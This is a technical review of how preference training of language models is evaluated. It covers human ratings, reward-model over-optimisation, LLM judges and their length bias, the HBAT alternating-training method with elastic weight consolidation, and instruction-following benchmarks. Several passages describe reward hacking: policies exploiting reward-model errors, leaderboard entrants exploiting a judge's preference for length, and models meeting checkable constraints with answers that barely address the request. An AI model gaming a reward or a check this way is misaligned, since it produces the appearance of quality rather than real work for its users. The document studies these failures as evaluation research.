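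The labellers also rated single summaries from one to seven for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Summaries from the larger preference-trained model received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model's and 23% for the posters' own. Rating each quality separately helps because an overall preference can hide a trade-off. In one post, a woman worried that shopping for a wedding dress would make her cry about her absent mother. One summary described her as having doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite written. The other was accurate but missed the gist. The labellers preferred the inaccurate summary by four to three.

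Wang and colleagues used the same four aspects for summaries but allowed only scores of 1, 4 and 7. For dialogue, their raters scored fluency, accuracy, toxicity, helpfulness and overall quality. Raters may lower the helpfulness or accuracy score when a model disobeys an instruction, but no aspect measures disobedience separately, whereas Ouyang and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about it. Fluency can fall while a model follows instructions as well as before, so a mixed result on these aspects is only indirect evidence about the conflict between the stages.

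### Optimising the score

The reward model's average score on test prompts is the least expensive measure of preference and the easiest to misread. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of PPO models against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. At first, labellers liked the summaries better as the reward rose. With further optimisation, predicted preference kept rising while actual preference fell, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

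A gain on the reward model used in training shows that the optimiser worked, but not that the training was sound, because the score also rises when a model exploits the reward model's errors. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons is a better check, though it may well have learned some of the same errors.

Stiennon and colleagues found several such errors. They asked people to improve summaries, and had other people and the reward model choose between the old and new versions. When the improved version was longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred it 89% of the time. When it was shorter, people preferred it about 76% of the time and the reward model only 63% or 66% (the paper gives both figures). The smaller reward model usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even for a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask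 for advice. Most of the training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice.

The reward model was also less accurate on dialogue, where Wang and colleagues reported 65% accuracy, compared with 75% on summaries. A higher reward is therefore a less reliable sign of human preference on dialogue.

Optimising for ROUGE is no safer than optimising for a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest score. Human preference for the chosen summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when the score was ROUGE than when it came from a reward model.

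ROUGE also agreed less often with labellers as the models improved. When labellers compared two summaries from a supervised model, they chose the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from a preference-trained model, this fell to about 50%, which is chance. On those summaries, log probability under the supervised model, which the first stage of training raises, also did no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. Among these summaries, then, staying closer to the demonstrations neither helped nor clearly hurt.

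ROUGE is unreliable even as a rough test of forgetting, because the result depended on how the models' outputs were sampled, which is separate from training. The preference-trained models scored slightly lower than the supervised ones when the models always chose the most likely next token, and higher when sampling was more random. Preference training therefore appeared to move the model away from the references in the first case and towards them in the second.

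### Models as judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so most later studies use a strong language model as the judge. The judge reads the prompt and two answers, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which it prefers the answer from the model being tested. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human labellers 65% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66%).

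Two judges with the same agreement rate can make different kinds of mistakes. If a judge reverses a quarter of its verdicts at random, a model that should win 60% of the time will win $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 55\%$. Its lead shrinks by half, and detecting it takes about four times as many prompts, but the ranking of models stays right on average. If a judge reverses the same share of verdicts but always in favour of the longer answer, it can rank the wrong model first, and adding prompts will only make the wrong result look more certain.

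Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, name several known biases of this second kind, which favour long answers, answers with lists and answers in one position in the prompt. Randomising the order of the answers deals with the position bias. Length bias is harder to correct because people also like longer answers, so the designers of AlpacaEval, a benchmark built on the 805 AlpacaFarm test instructions, at first made no correction for it. Once developers began to compete on the leaderboard, models could benefit from the bias more than human preferences would justify.

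PandaLM, which Wang and colleagues used for dialogue, is a smaller model trained to compare two answers to an instruction. Anyone can keep a fixed copy, so the judge doesn't change over time. It can also rate two answers as tied, so the win rate depends on how ties are counted. With 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, the win rate is 40% if ties count as nothing, 55% if they count as half a win, and 57% if they are excluded. A specialised judge is also trained on labels, and the same questions about bias apply to them.

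The judge and the demonstrations may also come from the same source, as they did in Fernando and colleagues' experiments. The win rate may then mix the two objectives the experiment was meant to separate.

### Correcting a judge for length

The 2024 version of AlpacaEval corrects for length in much the same way as the Reddit study did. For each model $m$, Dubois and colleagues fit the judge's verdicts on prompts $x$ with

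$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(a_m + b_m \tanh\!\frac{\Delta}{s} + c_m\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $a_m$ is the general quality of the model relative to its opponent, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, an extra page adds little once an answer is already much longer than the opponent's. Deleting the middle term and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. If $a_m$ is −0.5 and extra length adds 0.6 on a typical prompt, the raw win rate is about $\sigma(0.1) = 52\%$ and the length-controlled rate is about $\sigma(-0.5) = 38\%$.

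As a test, they told several models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table gives the models' win rates, in per cent, against the normal answers of a GPT-4 Turbo model.

| Model | Raw, concise → detailed | Length-controlled, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.9 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 21.6 → 33.8 |
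| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 18.2 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 → 24.6 | 23.0 → 23.2 |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points, more than most training methods do. After the correction, the range was about 10 points. Some of that remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and the site's users may also have superficial tastes. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones that had gone through preference training, which Dubois and colleagues considered consistent with developers having exploited the length bias. Raw win rates therefore probably overstate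 what preference training achieved for some models.

The corrected score also has limits. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a single Llama-3-8B model varied between 23% and 29%, depending only on the length it was told to aim for. The regression estimates how the judge would choose between answers of equal length, even for prompts where the user has set a limit. If a model writes 300 words when the user asked for 50, the correction removes any advantage the extra length gave it but adds no separate penalty for exceeding the limit.

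Later results show that the choice between the two scores can determine whether a training run looks successful. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with answers that other models had written. The length-controlled win rate rose from 24.6% to 27.7%, while the raw one fell from 24.5% to 22.9%, and the answers became 17% shorter. Neither change is large compared with the sampling error on 805 prompts, so the disagreement is too weak to support a theory. After two rounds of DPO on the model's own answers, the raw win rate rose by 26 points and the length-controlled one by 20, with answers 29% longer than at the start. Most of the improvement remained after correcting for length, as it had on Reddit summaries.

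### Unfamiliar prompts and loss of variety

A model can do well on prompts like those it was trained on and badly elsewhere. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by comparing supervised training, PPO and best-of-16. Best-of-16 samples sixteen answers from the supervised model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Their main models all started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

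The models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on Reddit posts and on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Best-of-16 performed best on both, followed by PPO and then the supervised model. Every method did worse on news by a similar amount, so the preference-trained model was better on news mainly because it was already better on Reddit.

On instruction following, PPO came first on all three test sets. Its advantage in generalising was clearest on "sequential instructions", prompts that ask for several steps, often with each step depending on the last. This is some of the more direct evidence in the literature that a preference stage can make a model better at doing what it is told, because an answer that skips a step should lose the comparison. However, GPT-4 chose the better answer overall and did not check each step. PPO models also tend to write longer answers, and these win rates are not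 adjusted for length.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, offer some theory for the general finding. They assume that the reward is a linear function of fixed features and that the data cover those features well enough. Under these assumptions, they bound the difference between performance on the training sample and beyond it. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves it. Bounds of this kind normally concern new prompts from the same distribution, so they don't explain why PPO did better on a different kind of instruction.

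Kirk and colleagues also found a drawback to PPO, which is that its summaries were less varied. They sampled sixteen summaries for each of 500 posts and measured variety by counting distinct word sequences and comparing numerical representations of meaning. On both measures, PPO summaries of the same post were much more alike than supervised ones. PPO summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. A third measure, based on logical contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

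Some of this loss of variety is expected from the objectives. The supervised stage spreads probability over everything the demonstrators might write, and the preference stage concentrates it on what scores well. Held-out demonstrations should therefore become less likely, which is a real conflict between the two training losses. A user who asks for one summary may never notice the reduced variety, but someone who wants twenty different story openings will notice at once. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that the supervised and reward-based steps affect variety differently depending on whether it is measured in next-token predictions or in whole answers, so the preference stage isn't always responsible for a loss of variety.

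In Kirk and colleagues' runs, raising the KL penalty $\beta$ lowered both performance and the variety of summaries for a single post, so it did not trade one for the other. This is surprising because the formula for $\pi^*$ implies that a large enough penalty returns the model to the supervised one, including its variety. Presumably PPO stopped well short of the optimum. Kirk and colleagues left open how far better methods could preserve both quality and variety.

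### A sound test of the trade-off

Testing whether the preference stage damages what the supervised stage taught requires scoring both objectives at every checkpoint, starting with the supervised model. The optimality gap and the ideal distance score them using the training losses, but a low loss doesn't guarantee answers that people like. It would be more informative to measure the loss on held-out demonstrations, the win rate and, separately, how well the model follows instructions. If the loss on the demonstrations and instruction following get worse while the win rate improves, and no jointly trained model does well on all three, there is probably a trade-off. If only the loss on the demonstrations gets worse, the model may have found a better way to follow instructions.

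The win rate itself needs some care:

- **Opponent.** Every checkpoint should face the same stored answers to the same prompts, with the same sampling temperature. Otherwise a change of opponent can look like progress.
- **Length.** The raw and length-controlled scores should appear together, along with the average length of the answers. On prompts with an explicit limit, a program should check the limit as well.
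- **Judge.** The judge should have had no part in the training, either as a reward model or as a source of labels or demonstrations. Sun and colleagues, for instance, labelled their training pairs with a small preference model called PairRM and tested on AlpacaEval. A sample of human verdicts can then show whether the judge errs in one direction.
- **Repeated runs.** A single run can't separate the effect of a method from the luck of its random seed. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with between three and ten seeds, because both the order of the data and the initial values of the last layer affected the result.

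Sampling error alone is larger than many published differences. If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $n = 600$, the standard error is 2 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 56% to 64%. Wang and colleagues tested on roughly 655 Reddit posts and 605 instructions, so their win rates have about this much uncertainty. If two models' win rates each have a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, and a lead of less than about 5.5 points could easily be due to chance.

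Using the same prompts for both models usually helps, since some prompts are easy for both and others hard for both. Suppose that the two models get the same verdict on 480 of 600 prompts, that only the first wins on 75, and that only the second wins on 45. The first leads by 30 prompts, or 5 points. The standard error of that lead depends on the 120 prompts where the verdicts differ, and comes to

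$$\frac{\sqrt{120 - 30^2/600}}{600} \approx 0.018$$

A lead of 5 points with an error of 1.8 is fairly convincing, while the cruder calculation would have left it in doubt. Readers need the verdict on each prompt, or at least the three counts, to calculate the smaller error, but most papers print only the two win rates.

The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts. If three runs of the same method have win rates of 57%, 60% and 63%, they differ by more than the choice of prompts alone would explain. Testing each run on ten thousand prompts wouldn't make the next run's win rate any more predictable.

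## The alternating-training experiment on summarisation and dialogue

Wang and colleagues, who named the conflict between the stages, also proposed a remedy called hybrid alignment training (HBAT) in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. They tested it on Reddit summaries and on dialogue using AlpacaFarm instructions. HBAT had a higher GPT-4 win rate than two-stage training in all eight comparisons. Its lead on summaries is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, but its lead on dialogue could be chance. It is harder to tell whether HBAT won by resolving a conflict, because the team never measured one directly.

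### Alternating between parts of the data

HBAT splits the demonstrations and the preference data into $N$ non-overlapping parts each. The model trains on the first part of the demonstrations, then the first part of the preference data, then the second part of the demonstrations, and so on, ending with preference data. With $N = 1$, this is ordinary two-stage training. Wang and colleagues used two parts for dialogue and ten for summarisation, so a dialogue model went through four short stages and a summarisation model through twenty.

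Wang and colleagues took the idea from interactive multi-objective optimisation, in which a person looks at a Pareto-optimal solution and says which objective to favour, and the algorithm then searches for a solution that suits them better. They give the preference stage the role of this "decision maker". The analogy is loose, since the preference stage trains the same parameters on its own loss rather than choosing between finished models. HBAT has no weight like the $\lambda$ in $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$, so the balance between the objectives depends indirectly on the data, the learning rates and the length of each part. The convergence guarantee in the simplified model covers random alternation at every step, but not alternation in large parts.

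Training on one part of the data can last long enough for the model to forget what it learned from the other objective. Half of the dialogue demonstrations is 5,000 examples, and three passes through them in batches of 64 take about 235 steps, all on one objective. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second component, which keeps the parameters near the values they had before each switch.

### Elastic weight consolidation

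This second ingredient is a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Their picture is of a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs on the parameters that matter most to the old task. A network that has learned task A and now trains on task B minimises

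$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

where $\theta^*_A$ is the set of parameters after task A, $F_i$ is the stiffness for parameter $i$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of all the springs together. (The papers write $\lambda$ for $\mu$.) If two parameters each move by 0.1, with $\mu = 1$ and stiffnesses of 100 and 0.01, the first adds 0.5 to the loss and the second 0.00005.

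The stiffness is a diagonal element of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*_A}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*_A}$$

One estimates $F_i$ by sampling the trained model's answers to the old prompts, taking the derivative of each answer's log probability with respect to the parameter, and averaging the squares of these derivatives. Near a minimum of the old loss, $F_i$ equals the second derivative of that loss. With $\mu = 1$, the penalty is then an estimate of how much the old loss would rise, and training on task B can proceed without the old data.

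The estimate gets worse as the parameters move further from where supervised training stopped. In the one-parameter example, the parameter is the model's tendency towards brevity, and the supervised stage stops at $\theta = 10$, where $F$ is 0.0017. The EWC penalty for returning to 0 would be 0.08, but the supervised loss would rise by 0.69.

Many programs replace the model's own answers in the formula with the labelled ones, which gives the "empirical" Fisher information. In the same example this makes $F$ 148 times smaller. A model that already gives the demonstrated answer 99.3% of the time has almost no gradient on it, so the EWC penalty is weakest exactly where the supervised stage succeeded. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) found that the choice of version can affect accuracy in image classification. On a series of five tasks, final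 accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.3% with the empirical version and 84.9% with the exact one. On an easier series of digit tasks, every version did equally well at its best setting, but one common shortcut needed a $\mu$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. The method that Wang and colleagues call the original EWC uses the empirical version.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested penalising changes to all weights equally. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. The equal penalty preserved much of the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly, whereas EWC let it learn the second while retaining the first.

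They designed EWC for long sequences of tasks, where storing and replaying all the old data would be impractical, and they noted that networks don't forget when training interleaves data from every task. A developer training a language model in two stages usually still has the demonstrations, so mixing them in is an obvious alternative to EWC. This worked well when Fernando and colleagues tried it.

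### Importance measured by movement

The Fisher calculation is expensive for a large model. It needs a separate gradient for every training example and one stored number for every parameter. Wang and colleagues replaced it with something much cheaper, the distance that each block of parameters moved during training:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{|\theta_i|}\sum_{j}\big(\theta_{i,j}^{\text{before}} - \theta_{i,j}^{\text{after}}\big)^2, \qquad F_i = F_{\max}\,\frac{e^{C_i}}{\sum_k e^{C_k}}$$

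Now $i$ stands for a whole block, presumably a weight matrix, and $j$ for the numbers inside it. $C_i$ is the mean squared change in the block, and $F_{\max}$ caps the stiffness. When the model trains on preferences, the springs pull it towards the parameters it had after the latest part of the demonstrations, and when it returns to demonstrations, towards those it had after the latest preference part. From the second round on, $C_i$ adds up the changes from all earlier parts of the same kind.

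A block can be important even if training moves it little. If pretraining had already given a block the values needed for answering questions, the supervised stage would barely change it. The formula would then give it a low importance score, although changing it could ruin the answers.

As printed, the formula would also give the springs nearly equal stiffness, and the equal-stiffness version did poorly on scrambled digits. The supervised learning rate was $10^{-5}$. If the team used Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, each step moved a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. The 235 steps on one dialogue part could then move it by about 0.0023, so $C_i$ is no more than about 0.0000055. That puts $e^{C_i}$ between 1 and 1.0000055 for every block, and the stiffnesses would be equal to within one part in 100,000. On summaries, with ten parts adding up, they would still differ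 by less than a tenth of one per cent. These estimates are not in the paper, and they would be wrong if the code rescales the changes before taking exponentials.

On dialogue with the 7-billion-parameter model and DPO, the version of EWC that weights parameters by their movement had a win rate of 58.10%, and the original EWC had 58.32%, which is no real difference. The movement-based version took 1.26 times as long as DPO and used 61 GB of memory, while the original took 1.64 times as long and used 74 GB. Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that movement is a good substitute for Fisher information. It may also be that the weighting hardly matters, and that the benefit comes from staying near the earlier parameters at all. A run that weighted all parameters equally would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

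Its nearest substitute is a variant that freezes the 20% of parameters with the highest importance scores. This variant had lower win rates than HBAT in every comparison, and with PPO on the 13-billion-parameter dialogue model it also did worse than plain two-stage training, at 56.37% against 61.16%. Because freezing prevents any change in the chosen parameters, the result provides little evidence about how strongly changes to different blocks should be restrained.

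The number of stages may also be a problem. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived their penalty for only two tasks, and that others have questioned its use for more. HBAT's summarisation training has twenty stages, although they alternate between only two objectives.

### The comparison with two-stage training

Wang and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tried PPO and DPO for the preference stage. They compared HBAT with supervised training alone, ordinary two-stage training, and two methods that combine objectives. One of these methods adds a loss on pretraining text to PPO, as Ouyang and colleagues had done, and the other adds a PPO loss to the supervised stage.

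The team kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward-model score on validation prompts, and chose HBAT's checkpoint the same way after each part. For the table below, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the reference answers on about 655 posts or 605 instructions. All figures except those in the last column are win rates in per cent or differences between win rates in percentage points.

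| Task, model and preference method | Supervised only | Two-stage | HBAT | HBAT's lead over two-stage | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 7B, PPO | 53.20 | 63.80 | 72.52 | 8.72 | 3.4 |
| Summaries, 7B, DPO | 53.20 | 61.37 | 70.58 | 9.21 | 3.5 |
| Summaries, 13B, PPO | 57.91 | 71.67 | 78.81 | 7.14 | 3.0 |
| Summaries, 13B, DPO | 57.91 | 69.40 | 74.92 | 5.52 | 2.2 |
| Dialogue, 7B, PPO | 43.49 | 55.63 | 57.12 | 1.49 | 0.5 |
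| Dialogue, 7B, DPO | 43.49 | 54.23 | 58.10 | 3.87 | 1.4 |
| Dialogue, 13B, PPO | 46.11 | 61.16 | 62.32 | 1.16 | 0.4 |
| Dialogue, 13B, DPO | 46.11 | 64.31 | 67.45 | 3.14 | 1.2 |

The last column is this report's calculation, because Wang and colleagues give no error bars. It treats the verdicts on the two models as independent samples, which probably overstates the error, since both models answered the same prompts. HBAT's lead is more than two standard errors in every summarisation row and less than two in every dialogue row. All four dialogue results favour HBAT, which is some evidence of an advantage, but they share the same test prompts and each starting model appears in two of them, so they are not independent.

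The dialogue results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. For plain HBAT with PPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues report a dialogue win rate of 57.12% in the main results but 61.45% in an appendix that combines HBAT with a more efficient way of sampling answers. The two-stage figure is the same in both places. With the higher figure, HBAT's lead would be 5.8 points, or about two standard errors. The conclusion for this model therefore depends on which HBAT figure is right, and the difference between them is larger than any dialogue lead in the table.

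Wang and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter models on dialogue at different sampling temperatures. They generated answers three times at each setting and averaged the scores from PandaLM, the smaller judge model. HBAT scored higher than DPO did at any temperature. Averaging over repeated answers removes some noise, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same ranking.

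### Looking for the conflict

Two-stage training did better than supervised training in 26 of 28 comparisons of automatic scores. The comparisons cover seven scores (four for summaries and three for dialogue) in each of four combinations of model size and preference method. These scores therefore give almost no sign that preference training damaged what the supervised stage taught.

The two exceptions come from summaries by the 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summary, fell from 23.27 to 23.02, and BARTScore fell from −5.12 to −5.39. With PPO, both scores improved at both model sizes, and ROUGE-L for the smaller model rose from 22.60 to 25.85. Preference training therefore mostly moved the summaries closer to the references. Sampling may explain part of the difference. The team sampled with some randomness, and in Stiennon and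 colleagues' tests, preference-trained models scored above supervised ones on ROUGE only when sampling was more random.

The human ratings look different. The table shows average scores for the 13-billion-parameter models.

| Training | Summary accuracy | Summary overall | Dialogue fluency | Dialogue accuracy | Dialogue helpfulness | Dialogue overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 4.91 | 5.13 | 8.84 | 7.77 | 7.43 | 7.31 |
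| Two-stage, PPO | 4.63 | 5.16 | 8.39 | 7.62 | 7.47 | 7.72 |
| HBAT, PPO | 4.83 | 5.69 | 8.80 | 7.70 | 7.39 | 7.89 |
| Two-stage, DPO | 4.45 | 5.27 | 8.67 | 7.13 | 7.63 | 7.84 |
| HBAT, DPO | 5.01 | 5.49 | 8.79 | 7.80 | 7.51 | 7.96 |

Accuracy fell in every two-stage model, while the overall score rose. Summary accuracy fell from 4.91 to 4.63 with PPO, and dialogue accuracy fell from 7.77 to 7.13 with DPO. HBAT recovered most or all of the loss and had the best overall scores. This is the paper's best evidence that there is a trade-off between what the two stages teach and that alternating between them reduces it.

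The evidence is still thin. Wang and colleagues don't report how many answers were rated or how many people rated them, though their acknowledgements thank two people for their help. If there were 100 answers per model and individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of a difference would be 0.28, the same size as the fall in summary accuracy with PPO. The fall in dialogue accuracy with DPO would be 2.3 standard errors. The dialogue scale is also unclear. The written guidelines define scores of 1, 4 and 7, but averages above 8 and individual scores of 10 must come from a longer scale.

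One printed example illustrates how rough the ratings are. A user asks for the names of three Excel functions, the last of which returns the middle number of a set. For the last, the supervised model and HBAT both answer MID, which extracts characters from text, instead of MEDIAN. Both answers scored 6 for accuracy, but HBAT's scored 8 overall and the supervised model's scored 6.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of instruction following. For summaries, raters judged whether the facts matched the post, so a summary could break a length limit and still get full marks. For dialogue, they judged whether an answer contained misunderstandings, which is closer to measuring instruction following. In another example, a user asks for estimates and error margins for each term of the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilisations in the galaxy. The supervised model began with numerical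 ranges, as requested, while the two-stage model began by writing out the equation. Raters gave the two-stage model's answer 8 for helpfulness and the supervised model's answer 6. If such conflicts are common, helpfulness scores may reward drift away from instructions, which a direct measure of instruction following would detect.

On dialogue, both versions of HBAT scored lower on helpfulness than the matching two-stage models and slightly worse on toxicity. Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that HBAT is meant to reach a Pareto-optimal balance between the objectives, not the best score on each aspect. That may be so, but a Pareto improvement would leave no quality worse, so HBAT is a different compromise here, better on some qualities and worse on others.

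Wang and colleagues measured neither the angle between the gradients of the two losses nor the supervised loss on held-out demonstrations. The "optimization conflict" in their paper is only one possible explanation for the results.

### What produced the gain

To see which component helped, the team removed each in turn from the 7-billion-parameter dialogue model trained with DPO. The table gives GPT-4 win rates in per cent. Supervised training alone achieved 43.08%.

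| | Without weight constraints | With weight constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 53.80 | 56.92 |
| Alternating parts | 54.75 | 60.10 |

If the scores are taken at face value, alternation alone adds about 1 point, the constraints alone add 3, and the two together add 6. This would make sense if each short stage tends to erase what the model learned in the one before, so that alternation helps only when something limits the erasure. The PandaLM scores also suggest that alternation alone does not help, since the unconstrained alternating model scored 67.53 and two-stage DPO scored 69.97.

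However, these tests used the 200 validation prompts, for which the standard error of a difference is about 5 points. Even the 6.3-point gap between DPO and full HBAT is only 1.3 standard errors. Wang and colleagues also used the validation set to tune HBAT's settings and choose its checkpoints, which favours HBAT. On the separate test prompts, HBAT's lead over DPO shrank to 3.9 points.

The main text and appendix give different settings for dialogue. The main text lists two parts and reports that a cap $F_{\max}$ of 50 worked best, while the appendix lists ten parts for both tasks and a cap of 100 for dialogue. Wang and colleagues tried between one and five parts on dialogue and found that too many worsened the results, perhaps because each part then holds too few examples.

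There is no such breakdown for summaries, the task with the clear gains. One possible cause there has little to do with conflict. Wang and colleagues define the reference model in PPO and DPO as the model trained on instructions. If every round takes the newest such model as its reference, which the paper doesn't settle, the KL penalty starts from zero ten times. By the formula for $\pi^*$, and ignoring the supervised parts in between, ten rounds run to their optimum at the same reward would give

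$$\pi_{10}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{10\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is what a single round would give with a tenth of the penalty. Real training stops well short of each optimum, but the direction is clear. HBAT would be free to pursue the reward further than its two-stage rival, and its reward-model score on summaries was indeed higher, at 5.74 against 4.43 for the smaller model with PPO.

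HBAT's ROUGE-L scores and overall human ratings also rose, whereas stronger optimisation alone might have been expected to lower them. Wang and colleagues also observed less over-optimisation of the reward model during PPO training on dialogue, which the supervised steps may have helped to limit. A two-stage run with a smaller $\beta$, or with a reference model renewed ten times, would show how much the demonstrations contributed.

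The failure of the combined objectives is also weak evidence of conflict. Adding a PPO loss to supervised training cut the smaller model's win rate on summaries from 53.20% to 18.91%, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such methods still suffer from serious conflict. But in this baseline, PPO reinforces summaries written by a model that is still learning to summarise. Fernando and colleagues did get a combined objective to work, using DPO. Adding pretraining text to PPO also lowered the smaller model's win rate, from 63.80% to 56.26%, but that result concerns the remedy for the alignment tax, not a conflict with the demonstrations.

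### Later work

Fernando and colleagues' step-by-step switching followed a few months later. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) proposes merging the stages further by using a single loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$, at every step, with $\lambda$ much smaller than 1 so that imitation dominates. This removes the switches between stages, and so the need for springs, but it requires both kinds of data throughout training and a frozen reference model.

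*Maximize Your Diffusion* (2025) describes a similar use of repeated passes outside language models, on models that plan actions for control tasks. The researchers ran a sequence of reinforcement learning, DPO and supervised training several times. They kept the methods separate to avoid instability from optimising all the objectives at once, and found diminishing returns after two or three passes. Two parts were also enough for dialogue in HBAT's main settings, though the tasks are too different for the agreement to mean much.

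*Probing Preference Representations* (2025), a paper on evaluating reward models, cites HBAT along with several other works by the same group. Some developers still run the two kinds of training one after the other. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (July 2026) describes a supervised stage with fewer than 100,000 examples, followed by DPO. Its developers tested whether to mix pretraining text into the supervised stage, as a precaution against forgetting at this earlier stage.

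## Checkable instructions against preferred answers

Wang and colleagues did not count how often their models disobeyed an instruction. A few lines of code can count violations of a request such as "Summarise this post in one sentence", and researchers have used such checks to study whether preference training harms instruction-following and whether instruction-following training harms answer quality. In the published scores, preference training usually leaves constraint satisfaction unchanged or improves it, though in one recent run it lowered the score by four points before further training recovered most of the loss. Training on the checks alone does clearer harm, because models learn to satisfy the constraints with responses that barely answer the request.

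### How a program checks an answer

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction. Typical instructions set a maximum number of words, forbid a keyword, fix the number of bullet points or rule out commas. For each type, a short program checks whether a response complies. The team attached one to three instructions to an ordinary request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited every prompt by hand.

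The benchmark measures instruction-level accuracy, the share of instructions the model follows, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. A model with an independent 90% chance of following each instruction would follow all the instructions in a three-instruction prompt about 73% of the time. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on instruction-level accuracy and 76.9% on prompt-level accuracy.

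Even simple checks produce errors. If the user wants an email to end with a certain phrase and the model puts that phrase in bold, a plain text comparison marks the email as wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a "loose" score, which also accepts an answer if it passes after the program strips the bold marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. But the loose score may accept an answer that breaks the instruction, such as one that is too long until its first line is removed.

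By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that developers had overfitted to its 25 types of constraint, partly by generating training data from the same list. Their benchmark, IFBench, attaches 58 new constraints to 300 real user requests. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every $N$th word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench at the time. If a model improves only on IFEval, the gain may therefore reflect practice on familiar constraints.

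Both benchmarks are small. The standard error is 1.7 points for a score of 80% on IFEval and 2.6 points for a score of 30% on IFBench.

A win rate can't separate obedience from quality, because the judge gives a single verdict on both. A program checks only the constraint, so researchers need a second score for quality, preferably from a judge that sees the request without the constraint. The two scores don't always improve together. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on a smaller, better set of supervised examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality but not for IFEval, on which the full dataset did best.

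### Length limits

If preference training makes models worse at following instructions, the problem is most likely to appear with length limits, because judges and labellers favour long answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tested this by adding a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that three strong models had given to the same prompt without a limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37%.

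Models can fail at these rates even while shortening their answers to meet the limits. The limits were based on unrestricted answers from three models, including an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo. If that version had repeated its unrestricted answers, it would have broken the limit whenever another model's answer was shorter, which is about two thirds of the time if each model's answer was shortest equally often. It broke 46% of the limits, so it was shortening its answers, but often not by enough.

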